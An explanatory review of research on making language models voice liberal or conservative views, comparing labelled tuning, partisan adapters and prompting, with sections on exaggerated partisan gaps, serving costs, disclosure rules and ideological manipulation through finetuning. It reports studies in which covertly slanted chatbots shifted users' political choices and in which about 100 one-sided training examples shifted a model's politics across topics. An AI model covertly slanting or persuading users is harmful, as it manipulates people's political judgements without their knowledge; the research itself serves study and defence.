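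In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) also measured how far apart the two sides are from each other, which the 2023 study did not. They prompted 36 models, without tuning them, to write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion. Nearly all the models were further from each side's emotions than liberals and conservatives were from each other. Asking for a liberal or conservative tweet brought 8 of 12 instruction-tuned models closer to the intended side on COVID-19, but the mismatch remained.

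If Llama-2-chat started out in the same position, much of its emotional distance from conservatives was unrelated to conservatism. Reducing that distance is still useful, but a model could do it without learning anything about politics.

Studies suggest that finetuning on tweets without ideology labels can make a model's posts more like people's. In *When Detection Fails*, GPT-4o-mini used emojis about eleven times as often as people did before finetuning and 1.6 times as often afterwards. The average length of its tweets fell from 230 characters to 150, close to the human average of 140. Its offensiveness score rose from 0.0085 to 0.022, almost the same as the human score of 0.021. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) similarly reports that prompted models lean towards positive emotions and that finetuned models' posts are closer to real ones on every similarity measure.

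Models can be made to write more like people in some ways without finetuning. Pagan and colleagues found that replies on X from nine prompted models differed from people's in 15 to 20 common categories, such as affection and optimism. With each model's best settings, which usually included samples of the user's own posts, only seven categories still differed, and only for three of the models. Toxicity remained one of the clearest signs that a model had written a reply.

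Tuning a model to imitate politically engaged users seems to bring similar gains. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) tuned a small Llama model on tweets by politicians and their followers. Its score for matching the emotions of real English posts rose from 0.44 to 0.56, and for replies from 0.34 to 0.48. The tuned model was still wrong much of the time, though matching each post's emotion is a stricter test than matching the overall mix of emotions.

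### The missing controls

Two more training runs would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels. One is to tune the same Llama on the same tweets with instructions that don't name an ideology, such as "Generate a perspective towards Congress", and then ask it for liberal and conservative tweets. Any improvement would come from learning Twitter's style and topics, perhaps helped by what Llama already associated with "liberal" and "conservative". Jiang and colleagues ran a control of this kind with a much weaker model, GPT-2, which they trained on unlabelled tweets from both sides.

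The other is to keep the ideology labels but assign them at random. The instructions then look like those in the real recipe, but the label carries no information about the tweet. Random labels also teach the model to disregard the words "liberal" and "conservative", so this version should show a smaller partisan gap than the one trained without labels. If the properly labelled model performs better than the shuffled one but not the unlabelled one, most of its performance comes from what Llama already knew.

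The paper shows that a tuned model beats an untuned one on some measures, but neither run tests whether a single model represents the two sides as well as separate models do. To test that, the researchers would have had to train two more Llama-2 adapters, one on the liberal tweets and one on the conservative tweets.

Two adapters of the usual size have twice as many trainable weights as one, so a tie would slightly favour the single model. Including a pair of half-sized adapters would make the comparison fairer. Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the difference between one model and two could easily be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same version.

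No later study seems to have done this, though several have done part of it:

- *Llama meets EU* (2024) tuned a separate Llama adapter for each of five groups in the European Parliament, turning debate titles into questions and speeches into answers. It compared them with the untuned Llama but not with one model for all five groups.
- Koniaris and colleagues did the opposite with UK speeches, training models that each cover every party, without a separate model per party. They also discarded and regenerated speeches that failed quality checks. The untuned models failed more often, so this filtering probably made the benefit of tuning look smaller.
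- *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) trained three classifiers of comments on LGBTQ+ news, one for each political affiliation among the people who had labelled the comments, and a fourth on the majority's labels. The fourth never sees an affiliation, so it is an unlabelled control for a task that doesn't involve writing.

The exploratory test by Törnberg and colleagues in 2026 comes closest to the full comparison. Using labels in one model separated the sides better than using two models did for Mistral, but much worse for a small Qwen. The test measured how often the answers differed, but not whether they differed in the way that real Democrats and Republicans do.

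### Too far apart and too alike

The partisan gap in a model's answers can be too small or too large. Training can erase the gap, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' unlabelled GPT-2. Recent work on prompted models mostly finds the parties too far apart and the members of each party too similar.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on scales from the American National Election Studies, most of them running from 1 to 7. They compared the answers with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves. Their formula for exaggeration is

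$$\hat m_R=(1+\gamma)\,m_R-\gamma\,m_D$$

where $m_R$ and $m_D$ are the average positions of real Republicans and Democrats, $\hat m_R$ is the model's position for Republicans, and $\gamma$ is zero if there is no exaggeration. If Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 puts Republicans at 6. The same exaggeration on the other side puts Democrats at 2, and the gap doubles from 2 points to 4.

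The formula is based on a theory of how people form stereotypes, which holds that a trait seems typical of a group if it is much more common there than in the rival group, even if few members have it. Jeoung and colleagues found this pattern in the models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.

The models exaggerated more than human respondents did when answering the same question about the parties. The human comparison matters because a party isn't the same as its voters. The Republican Party's platform may be to the right of the average Republican, in which case a model that places it there is correct. Prompts that warned the model about stereotyping, or asked it to reconsider or give reasons, reduced the exaggeration without removing it.

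Newer models also exaggerate partisan differences. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had them answer the same questions. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's answers. Within a party, the spread of simulated opinion was 41% to 91% of the human level.

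The strongest of the three models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, was the furthest from human respondents on all of these statistics. It answered all of a person's questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent. Even so, a stronger model evidently doesn't guarantee more realistic partisans.

The usual ways to make simulated respondents' answers more varied are to tell the model that real people hold mixed views, to give each simulated person a life story, or to make the sampling more random. Bang and colleagues found that these methods make each simulated person's answers too inconsistent. Real Republicans differ from one another, but each one mostly gives the same answer when asked again ten days later. With these methods, simulated respondents on Qwen were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people.

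Their own method gives each simulated person a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values, and some issues on which the person is more liberal or conservative than others who share their politics. It then adjusts the answers to match each party's published survey totals. With Qwen on their main survey, the method brought consistency to 95% of the human level, and it reproduced the real pattern of which opinions go together about as well as the best remedies did.

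Giving a model more information about a person can make its imitation more of a caricature. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* had models reply to posts as 1,186 real X users. DeepSeek's replies for Republicans supported the Republican side 45% of the time when it received only a number for the user's political leaning, and 95% of the time when it received the user's bio and 30 past tweets instead. For politically neutral users, the same change reduced the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%. DeepSeek's replies used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as real ones did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10–15 times as often. The caricature was stronger for the right than for the left.

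These studies all use prompted models, and none tests a single labelled model trained on tweets. Training on real data may well reduce the exaggeration, since the disagreements between groups in Suh and colleagues' tuned model resembled those in the surveys. We can't tell from either the divergence or the accuracy whether He and colleagues' model exaggerates or flattens the differences between groups.

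### How far to trust the classifier

All of He and colleagues' results depend on classifiers. In their 2024 study, they detected the same kinds of emotion and moral theme and reported F1 scores of about 0.71 for both classifiers. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The emotion classifier did better on a sample of the abortion tweets, with an average accuracy above 0.9.

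Classification errors shrink the measured gap. If a classifier judges support or opposition correctly 80% of the time, a real split of 70% and 30% comes out as 62% and 38%, and the gap falls from 40 points to 24. This does little harm when the classifier makes the same errors on the model's tweets. But if it is right 95% of the time on the model's tidier writing, a perfectly accurate model would have a measured gap of 36 points and would seem to exaggerate the difference by half.

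Such classification errors could also make tuning look more effective than it is. A classifier trained on human tweets may misclassify the prose of an untuned chatbot, so some of the measured improvement after tuning could come from the text becoming easier to classify.

*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) shows that classifiers can perform much worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Four common classifiers had F1 scores of 77 to 84 out of 100 on the kinds of text they were trained on, but only 41 to 55 on a set of political tweets left out of training. More training data and better settings raised the scores on those tweets to 62 for one classifier and 71 for another.

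Many newer studies use a large language model as the judge, which avoids training a classifier. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers often don't check such judges against human readers or against each other, though they used one themselves to sort their models' open answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* compared its judge, Gemma-3-27B, with human annotators, who agreed with it on 31 of 35 direct replies to politicians' posts and 28 of 35 quote-posts. That agreement is decent, but with only 35 cases, the true rate for quote-posts could be anywhere from about 64% to 90%.

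A judge should also have a neutral prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that assigning a model a political role can change how it classifies text, and that non-centrist roles often made its sentiment judgements less accurate.

### What questionnaires can add

Political questionnaires don't need a judge, because the model picks from fixed answers. However, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* showed that finetuning can change a model's score whether or not the training text is political. Llama 3's social score changed significantly for all four training tasks with non-political text, and for three of the four with political text. A changed score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned an ideology, unless training on opposite sides moves the score in opposite directions.

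*Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that the wording, the language of the test and the format of the answers also shift the scores for most models. The economic score is particularly unstable because it is based on only 18 questions. Having Qwen reason before it answers also moves its economic score to the left.

A model's questionnaire answers also don't reliably predict what it will write. *Whose Side Are You On?* compared three ways of getting Gemma-3-12B's stance on the same post: multiple-choice questions, a direct reply and a quote-post. All three gave the same stance only 48.9% of the time, even after the researchers removed cases where the multiple-choice answers contradicted each other. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements by hand and found that only three of the 90 labels were judge errors. More often, the model had expressed its view weakly or missed the main point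 of the post.

Longer scenarios may reveal more about a model's views. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through twenty role-plays that ended in a decision. At their peak, the role-plays brought out about 0.75 more strongly expressed values, out of ten, than direct questions did. Commitment to a position rose by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale between the first stage and the decision, but the later answers also varied more with the scenario's wording.

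The most relevant evidence about a model trained to write as a conservative is the text it produces. A questionnaire is a useful extra check when real members of each side have answered the same questions.

### A short test protocol

1. Choose the issues, prompts and measures before training. Include events that happened after the training text ends, and collect real reactions from both sides.
2. Train a labelled model, an unlabelled one, one with shuffled labels and two separate partisan models, all from the same starting model and the same text. Repeat each with at least three random seeds. Test the untuned model with a plain prompt and with a few examples.
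3. Generate 1,000 posts per side for each issue. With that many, chance alone moves a partisan gap by only about two points. Count refusals and broken outputs instead of replacing them.
4. Mix the real and generated posts together and classify them without revealing their source. Have people of different politics check a few hundred of each, and report the error rates for real and generated posts separately.
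5. For each issue, report the divergence for each side, the gap ratio $G$ and the variety of opinion within each side. Check that the model's conservative posts are closer to real conservatives than to real liberals, and the reverse.
6. Put two reference points next to every divergence. The distance between two random halves of one side's real posts serves as the sampling floor. The distance between real liberals and real conservatives is the score for getting the wrong side entirely.
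7. If a questionnaire is part of the test, reword the questions, change the order of the answers and ask again. Allow the model to decline.

The labels work as intended if the labelled model's gap ratio is closer to 1 than the ratios of the unlabelled and shuffled versions. Using one model instead of two is justified if the labelled model also matches each side as closely as the separate models do, within the variation between seeds, on both old and new events.

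## Choosing between one tuned model, two adapters and a prompt

Nobody has run the full comparison between one labelled model and two partisan ones, so for now the choice depends on cost, convenience and control. He et al. relied heavily on the cost argument, but two partisan models need about as much total training time as one, and they take up very little storage as adapters.

### What a second model costs

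If He and colleagues used every tweet, their 90 hours of training imply a speed of

$$\frac{3\text{ passes}\times(4.76+4.76)\text{ million tweets}}{90\text{ hours}}\approx 317{,}000\text{ examples per hour}$$

If an A100 processor rents for $2 an hour, training costs $180 with either design. Only the other work, such as choosing settings and checking each model's output, doubles.

Storage is a different matter. Llama-2-7B has 6.74 billion weights, which at two bytes each come to 13.5 gigabytes, so two complete models need 27. An adapter of rank $r$ needs only $(m+n)r$ weights for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, as Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, explain. The original LoRA method adapted just the query and value matrices, which help the model relate the words in a text to each other. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and in each of them both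 matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. At rank 8, one adapter therefore has

$$(4{,}096+4{,}096)\times 8\times 2\times 32=4{,}194{,}304$$

weights, or 8.4 megabytes.

He and colleagues don't report the rank of their adapters or which matrices they adapted. Dettmers and colleagues matched ordinary finetuning only when they put adapters on every layer, so a realistic adapter may be larger, and the table includes that case.

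| Setup | Storage at 16 bits |
|---|---|
| One complete model | 13.5 GB |
| Two complete models | 27 GB |
| One model, two rank-8 adapters on query and value matrices | 13.5 GB + 17 MB |
| One model, two rank-8 adapters on all matrices in every layer | 13.5 GB + 80 MB |
| One model, two rank-64 adapters on all matrices in every layer | 13.5 GB + 640 MB |

Even the largest pair of adapters adds less than 5% to the model's size. For full finetuning, training memory is a bigger problem than storing a second copy of the model. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of memory per billion weights, so training a single Llama-2-7B would take about 108 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on the processor used by He and colleagues.

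### Running both sides at once

Serving several adapters from one model is now routine. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, a user can specify an adapter in a request in place of a model. The server can process that request in parallel with requests for other adapters and for the untuned model. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* documentation describes mixing adapters within a single batch. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains that the server multiplies the whole batch by the shared weights at once, then computes each request's adapter correction and adds it. One copy of Llama can therefore write a liberal and a conservative answer at the same time.

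This slows the server down when there are many adapters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, timed vLLM on batches of 256 requests. Going from 8 adapters to 128 raised the time per generation step from 36 to 80 milliseconds on Mistral-7B, and from 22 to 49 milliseconds on a smaller Llama model.

Part of the delay comes from wasted work. For each adapter, vLLM sets aside enough blocks of work to cover the entire batch. If a block covers 16 requests, each adapter gets 16 blocks for a batch of 256. An adapter needs only one of those blocks when 128 adapters have two requests each, but eight when two adapters have 128 requests each. The researchers didn't time two adapters, but the delay should be much smaller than with 128.

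A single labelled model can avoid the delay, because the operator can permanently add its one adapter to the weights and run it at the original speed. The operator then loses easy access on the same server to the untuned model, which is useful as a control.

Two complete copies are wasteful to run as well as to store. Besides the weights, the processor's memory must hold intermediate results for every conversation in progress, about half a megabyte per token for Llama-2-7B. An 80-gigabyte processor has room for roughly 127,000 tokens next to one copy of the model, and 101,000 next to two. The server must also read two sets of weights from memory to answer both sides. Shared serving avoids this waste. *LoRAForge* (2026) describes one set of base weights replacing a separate copy for each specialisation, with the adapters' own memory becoming a problem only when dozens or hundreds share a processor.

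### Switching, adding and withdrawing voices

A user might ask for the liberal reaction to a court ruling and then, in the same conversation, for the conservative one. With a single labelled model, the user changes one word in the new message, and the server reuses its intermediate results for the earlier text (the KV cache). If the operator has put the label in the system prompt, changing it alters the beginning of the text, so the server has to process the conversation again from that point.

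When a server switches from the liberal adapter to the conservative one mid-conversation, the cached results still come from the liberal adapter. The server can reprocess the conversation with the conservative adapter, which takes time, or reuse the cache and risk carrying over some of the liberal adapter's influence. That influence could be considerable. In *LoRazor*'s tests on medical, mathematical and other tasks, switching an adapter off while the model processed the prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching it off later, during the answer. Reprocessing is safer, and the delay is trivial for a short conversation. Van Mulders and colleagues already swap adapters turn by turn to simulate negotiations between Flemish parties.

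With either design, the liberal answer stays in the conversation and can still affect the conservative one. He et al. trained their model on one instruction and one tweet at a time, so its training included no conversations that switch ideology partway through. Researchers who want independent reactions should start a new conversation for each.

Adapters also make it easier to add a group, because the existing voices don't change. If a team collects 500,000 tweets by libertarians, training a new adapter takes under five hours at He and colleagues' speed, while retraining the labelled model on all three groups takes about 95 hours. Continuing to train the existing model on the new tweets and some old ones would be quicker than retraining it, but the team would then have to test all three voices again.

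The team can also update each adapter separately. If only the conservative data is out of date, they can replace the conservative adapter and keep every earlier liberal result comparable with later ones.

The drawback of two adapters is that each has to learn about a new politician or slang term separately. It is unclear how much this matters. Shared training helped Dhingra and colleagues' models of news labelled by date, but in Törnberg and colleagues' political experiments, the better design depended on the model. Sharing probably matters more when each group has a few hundred posts than when it has millions. A possible compromise is to train one adapter on everyone's text, copy it, and train each copy further on one side's text.

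The designs differ most in how easily an operator can withdraw a voice. NVIDIA's serving documentation describes one command that lists the loaded adapters and another that unloads an adapter by name. An operator who discovers that the conservative adapter produces slurs can remove it within seconds and leave the liberal one running. With a labelled model, the operator could block the word "conservative", but users could ask for a "right" or "Republican" perspective instead, and the weights would still contain what the model learned until it was retrained. Even after the operator unloads the conservative adapter, users can still prompt the original model to imitate a conservative.

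Audits are also simpler with adapters. NVIDIA's software requires the name in the request to match the adapter's name exactly, including capitalization, so a log of those names records which adapter produced each answer. A labelled model accepts any label, including ones it wasn't trained or tested on, such as "fascist".

Labelled models and adapters also differ in who chooses the political voice. In a labelled model, whoever writes the prompt chooses it, whether that is the operator, the user, or both with conflicting instructions. With adapters, the operator's software usually chooses, which keeps users from changing the voice unless the server accepts new adapters while it is running. According to vLLM's documentation, accepting new adapters this way is risky in production because users may then take part in managing them.

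### No training at all

Prompting takes fewer resources than either design. Two 2026 studies measured how far prompts alone can move a model's political answers, and their results seem to conflict at first.

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models in May 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4.3. Each model responded to 70 political statements with no persona and with each of twelve personas, choosing one of five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three levels of intensity. Each was a system prompt of 70 to 250 words, with phrases such as "You believe...". With ten repeats, this gave 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers.

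To compare the influence of the persona with that of the model, the researchers divided up the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread:

$$\eta^2_{\text{persona}}=\frac{\text{variation between personas}}{\text{total variation}}$$

| Source of variation | Economic axis | Progress–tradition axis |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Models responding differently to the same persona | 8.4% | 5.1% |

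These percentages depend on the design. The personas ran from revolutionary left to hardline right, which partly guaranteed a wide spread, as Bućan and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe an audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions. The choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance in that audit.

The persona prompts shifted every model. Even DeepSeek, the least responsive, moved by an average of 24 points on 0-to-100 scales, while Kimi K2 moved by 33. Prompt length doesn't explain the shift, because a neutral 228-word persona moved DeepSeek by only 4 points, while the four most extreme political personas moved it by an average of 38.

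Five of the seven models, however, gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical economic-left persona than under the next milder one. Hardline right-wing personas moved the models further (52 points) than radical left-wing ones did (38 points), but nearly all the models started on the left and so had further to move right. They came slightly closer to the left-wing extreme under the left-wing personas than to the right-wing extreme under the right-wing ones.

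The models also had trouble with unusual combinations of views. In a smaller experiment, Bućan and colleagues used four personas that each combined an economic position with a position on government authority, such as support for free markets and a minimal state. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed fairly close to their usual answers. The positions each took as the four personas enclosed only 13–15% of the political map, compared with 31–39% for the other four models. Six of the seven models came closer to the familiar combinations (left with libertarian, right with authoritarian) than to the unfamiliar ones. The questionnaire may be partly responsible, since some of its statements could measure several attitudes at once. Still, prompting may not produce a good free-market libertarian even when it produces a good conservative.

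*Political Plasticity* found that system prompts had much less effect. It asked models 200 yes-or-no questions, half on economic freedom and half on personal freedom, and compared their answers under left-wing and right-wing prompts. Most models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed their answers under the one-line prompts. The clear exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a Gemma model with only 2 billion weights. Spelling out the ideology's position on nine topics, such as gun control and immigration, made little difference.

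Sample answers had a larger effect. When the user's message included four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers, most models shifted, mainly on economic freedom, and adding more examples made the shifts larger.

The researchers reversed the test questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer. Most models then moved further than before but in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with answering consistently from the left or the right. Only Gemma and the GPT-5 models passed this check. A last experiment used the original and reversed questions, nine sample answers and six languages. The GPT-5 models shifted on both axes in every language, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, barely moved in English.

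The two studies agree about GPT-5, and most of their disagreement probably arises because they tested different models. *Political Plasticity* mainly tested small open models and older commercial ones, while Bućan and colleagues tested newer commercial systems with longer and more forceful prompts. A researcher who has to use a small open model, perhaps because the data is confidential, will probably need to train it. With a recent commercial model, it makes sense to try a prompt first.

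### A moved score is not a realistic partisan

Both studies count a shift in a model's answers as success. Bućan and colleagues also measured how close the extreme personas came to the ends of the scale, where few real voters would be. The models chose the neutral option 38% of the time without a persona and 2% of the time with the radical economic-left persona. Such a model is easy to steer, but real left-wingers are sometimes undecided.

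In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans to rate six statements about environmentally friendly shopping from 1 to 5. They then prompted GPT-4o to answer as a typical member of each party and compared its ratings with the human ones.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
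| Real people | 4.15 | 3.73 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o with a party prompt | 4.58 | 3.08 | 1.49 |

With the prompt, the gap was in the right direction but three and a half times too large. That is a greater exaggeration than Bang and colleagues found in newer models, although this result covers only one topic. Prompting can also make the gap too small. Stammbach and colleagues got nearly the same answer from a chatbot for rival Swiss parties.

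Whether this exaggeration matters depends on the chatbot's purpose. Lira Luttges and colleagues wanted people to learn about the other party by talking to a chatbot. Democrats had started with a picture of Republicans even more distorted than the chatbot's. After ten minutes of conversation, participants from both parties had beliefs about their opponents that were 0.39 points more accurate on the five-point scale, and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards them on a 100-point scale. The exaggerated Republican was good enough for that purpose, but would have been a bad basis for estimating how many Republicans buy green products.

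Prompting therefore suits brainstorming, teaching and rough comparisons between well-known groups. When the size of the disagreement matters, the prompted model's answers need to be checked against real answers from both sides, and training may work better, as it did in Suh and colleagues' survey tests.

### Persuasion and disclosure

Partisan chatbots can change their users' minds. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans divide a city budget among four services and discuss it with a chatbot. Without telling the participants, the researchers had prompted some chatbots to be liberal and others to be conservative. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot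 cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those of people who talked to a neutral chatbot.

That was GPT-3.5 with a few extra instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%, but these methods also made the models' claims less accurate. The figures don't carry over directly to political instruction tuning, which trains models to imitate rather than persuade, but a campaign could easily combine both kinds of training. Persuasion can also affect behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition after a persuasive conversation than after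 a non-political one.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI isn't enough to keep it from persuading them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages shifted people's views of policies by almost 10 points out of 100. Telling readers that an AI, rather than a human, had written the message changed that shift by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

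Naming a political slant may help more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Some first got a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced the change in belief by 28%, from 1.20 points to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. Warned participants argued back more but still changed their minds. The experiment didn't give ChatGPT a partisan viewpoint, so it doesn't show what an accurate label on a partisan chatbot would do. But in Fisher and colleagues' study, participants who noticed their chatbot's bias were no less influenced by it, although this part of the study wasn't randomised.

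An operator should still disclose the viewpoint, because users can't judge an answer well without knowing it. A specific label, such as "Simulated conservative, trained on tweets from 2019–20", should appear next to every answer, not just in the terms of service. Disclosure matters most when the ideology is set in a hidden system prompt or when software infers it from the user's past conversations. In the second case, as Bućan and colleagues point out, perhaps no one deliberately chose the viewpoint.

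### Neutrality rules

The US government has a neutrality rule for the language models that federal agencies buy, but not for private use. President Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the White House budget office (OMB) set out the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The rule bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

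On a plain reading, the exception covers a labelled model when the user types the label, and an adapter when the user picks it from a visible menu. A partisan adapter or system prompt that the user can't see seems to break the rule.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the rule in May. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and details of any changes a reseller has made, including finetuning. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The rule exempts national security systems and expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

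Developers mostly focus on their models' default behaviour. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all test for political slant. According to Bućan and colleagues, OpenAI checks for refusals, uneven coverage and emotional escalation, while Anthropic compares answers to paired prompts. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, criticise such tests for opaque methods and vague definitions of neutrality. Testing default behaviour also doesn't establish whether a customer may assign the model a viewpoint, so an operator has to check that model's usage policy or licence.

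Stray and colleagues propose a testable standard for answers on divisive issues. Among the answers for which one side's approval can't rise without the other's falling, they choose the one that both sides approve of most equally. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side came closest to the standard most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of these answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that argued only for their own side. A public information service therefore loses little approval by showing both views, and it needs only a prompt to do so.

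### Which option suits which purpose

| Purpose | Best starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming or teaching about well-known groups | Prompt on a recent commercial model | No training; the direction is usually right, though the gap may be too large |
| Public information on political questions | Prompt for a balanced answer | Both sides approve, and no hidden viewpoint is involved |
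| Estimating what share of a group holds an opinion | One labelled model tuned on survey percentages | It learns the spread of opinion within each group |
| Large samples of realistic posts from two sides | Try both a labelled model and two adapters | Training costs are about the same, and nobody knows which is more accurate |
| Many related groups with little text each | One labelled model | Groups can share what they have in common |
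| A community without a familiar name | Its own adapter | The model has no earlier associations for a prompt to draw on |
| Users who often change sides in one conversation | Labelled model, with the label in the latest message | The server doesn't have to reprocess the conversation |
| Groups that need separate updates | One adapter per group | An update leaves the other voices unchanged |
| A service that may have to withdraw or restrict a voice | One adapter per group, chosen by the operator's software | The operator can log and unload each voice by name |
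| A fixed reference point for studies over several years | Stored open model with one adapter per side | Commercial models change or disappear |

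## What the model says when no ideology is named

Whichever design an operator chooses, some prompts won't name an ideology. A user may forget the label, or ask the model that writes partisan tweets an ordinary question about taxes. The answer then depends on the model's default behaviour. If training on labelled tweets shifts that default, the operator gets a slanted model without asking for one. He and colleagues always named a side when testing their model, so their results don't show whether this happened.

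### Where the default comes from

The chat version of Llama 2 already had a default before He and colleagues trained it. Companies' own tuning seems to create much of a chat model's default. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* put policy questions from two large US election surveys to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It placed their answers on a scale derived from voters' answers, from about −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican).

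On the 2022 questions, the base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored close to voters who lean towards neither party. Llama's base version scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. All three instruction-tuned versions scored around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats' average of −3.06. Tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. The pattern was similar on the 2024 questions, with shifts of 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points.

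The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, rather than a centrist's moderate ones, and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans, so tuning seems to make a model's answers more consistent as well as shift them politically.

The survey prompt asked for a single word, "Support" or "Oppose", so a model that would normally hedge had to pick a side. That could explain the apparent conflict with the finding in *Whose Side Are You On?* that tuning makes models more neutral. The prompt also told each model to pretend to be a US voter, so the answers don't quite show its default behavior, but dropping that instruction changed relatively few answers in a wider check of 33 models.

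### One-sided training without labels

The clearest way to change a model's default stance is to train it on one side's answers without labelling them. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, measured how little text this takes. Two of the team had proposed the single labelled model a year earlier.

The researchers built IdeoINST, a dataset of about 6,000 instructions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They prompted GPT-4 to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each instruction, conveying the side's values without naming the side. They then finetuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, after removing any instructions that touched on the other five.

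GPT-4 classified the tuned models' answers as left, right or neutral, which gives a score of

$$S = p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{left}}$$

where each $p$ is a share of the answers. The score runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible shift is 2. Both models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including topics absent from their training data. This is spillover. GPT-3.5 moved further than Llama, and some of its rightward shifts on the economy came close to the maximum.

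Training on 100 examples about one topic was often enough to shift the model's answers on others. After training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, Llama's scores on the economy and race approached −1, and its score on immigration fell from roughly neutral to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers moved Llama well to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration.

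Llama's political leaning still shifted substantially even when Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan examples with the 52,000 general-purpose examples of the Alpaca dataset, a ratio of about 1 to 50. Training on Alpaca alone also moved Llama somewhat to the left, so general-purpose data isn't necessarily a neutral control.

These experiments probably overstate what an ordinary user would notice. The prompt Chen and colleagues list for generating answers asks for "a distinct political ideology" (right, left or neutral), so they measured which position a model picks when told to take one. Its answer to a plain question could be milder.

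### Economics lessons that change other opinions

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) used milder training data and more ordinary test questions. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers, left-leaning answers and balanced ones. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. A right-leaning answer might favour free-market solutions, but no answer contained slurs or conspiracy theories. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

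A judge model then scored the political lean of the copies' answers on other subjects, from criminal justice to holiday plans. On political topics outside economics, the right-leaning copy's answers had moved an average of 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning copy's 0.17 to the left. Scores barely changed on questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. A multiple-choice version that needed no judge gave the same pattern.

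When asked plainly what it thought of various groups of people, the right-leaning copy gave extreme answers in 28% of samples, while the original GPT-4.1 gave none. The size of the effect depends on the model. In Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, the average shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

A model can shift politically without anyone intending it. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant with an emphasis on diversity, moved GPT-4.1 about 90% as far left as the left-leaning economics answers did.

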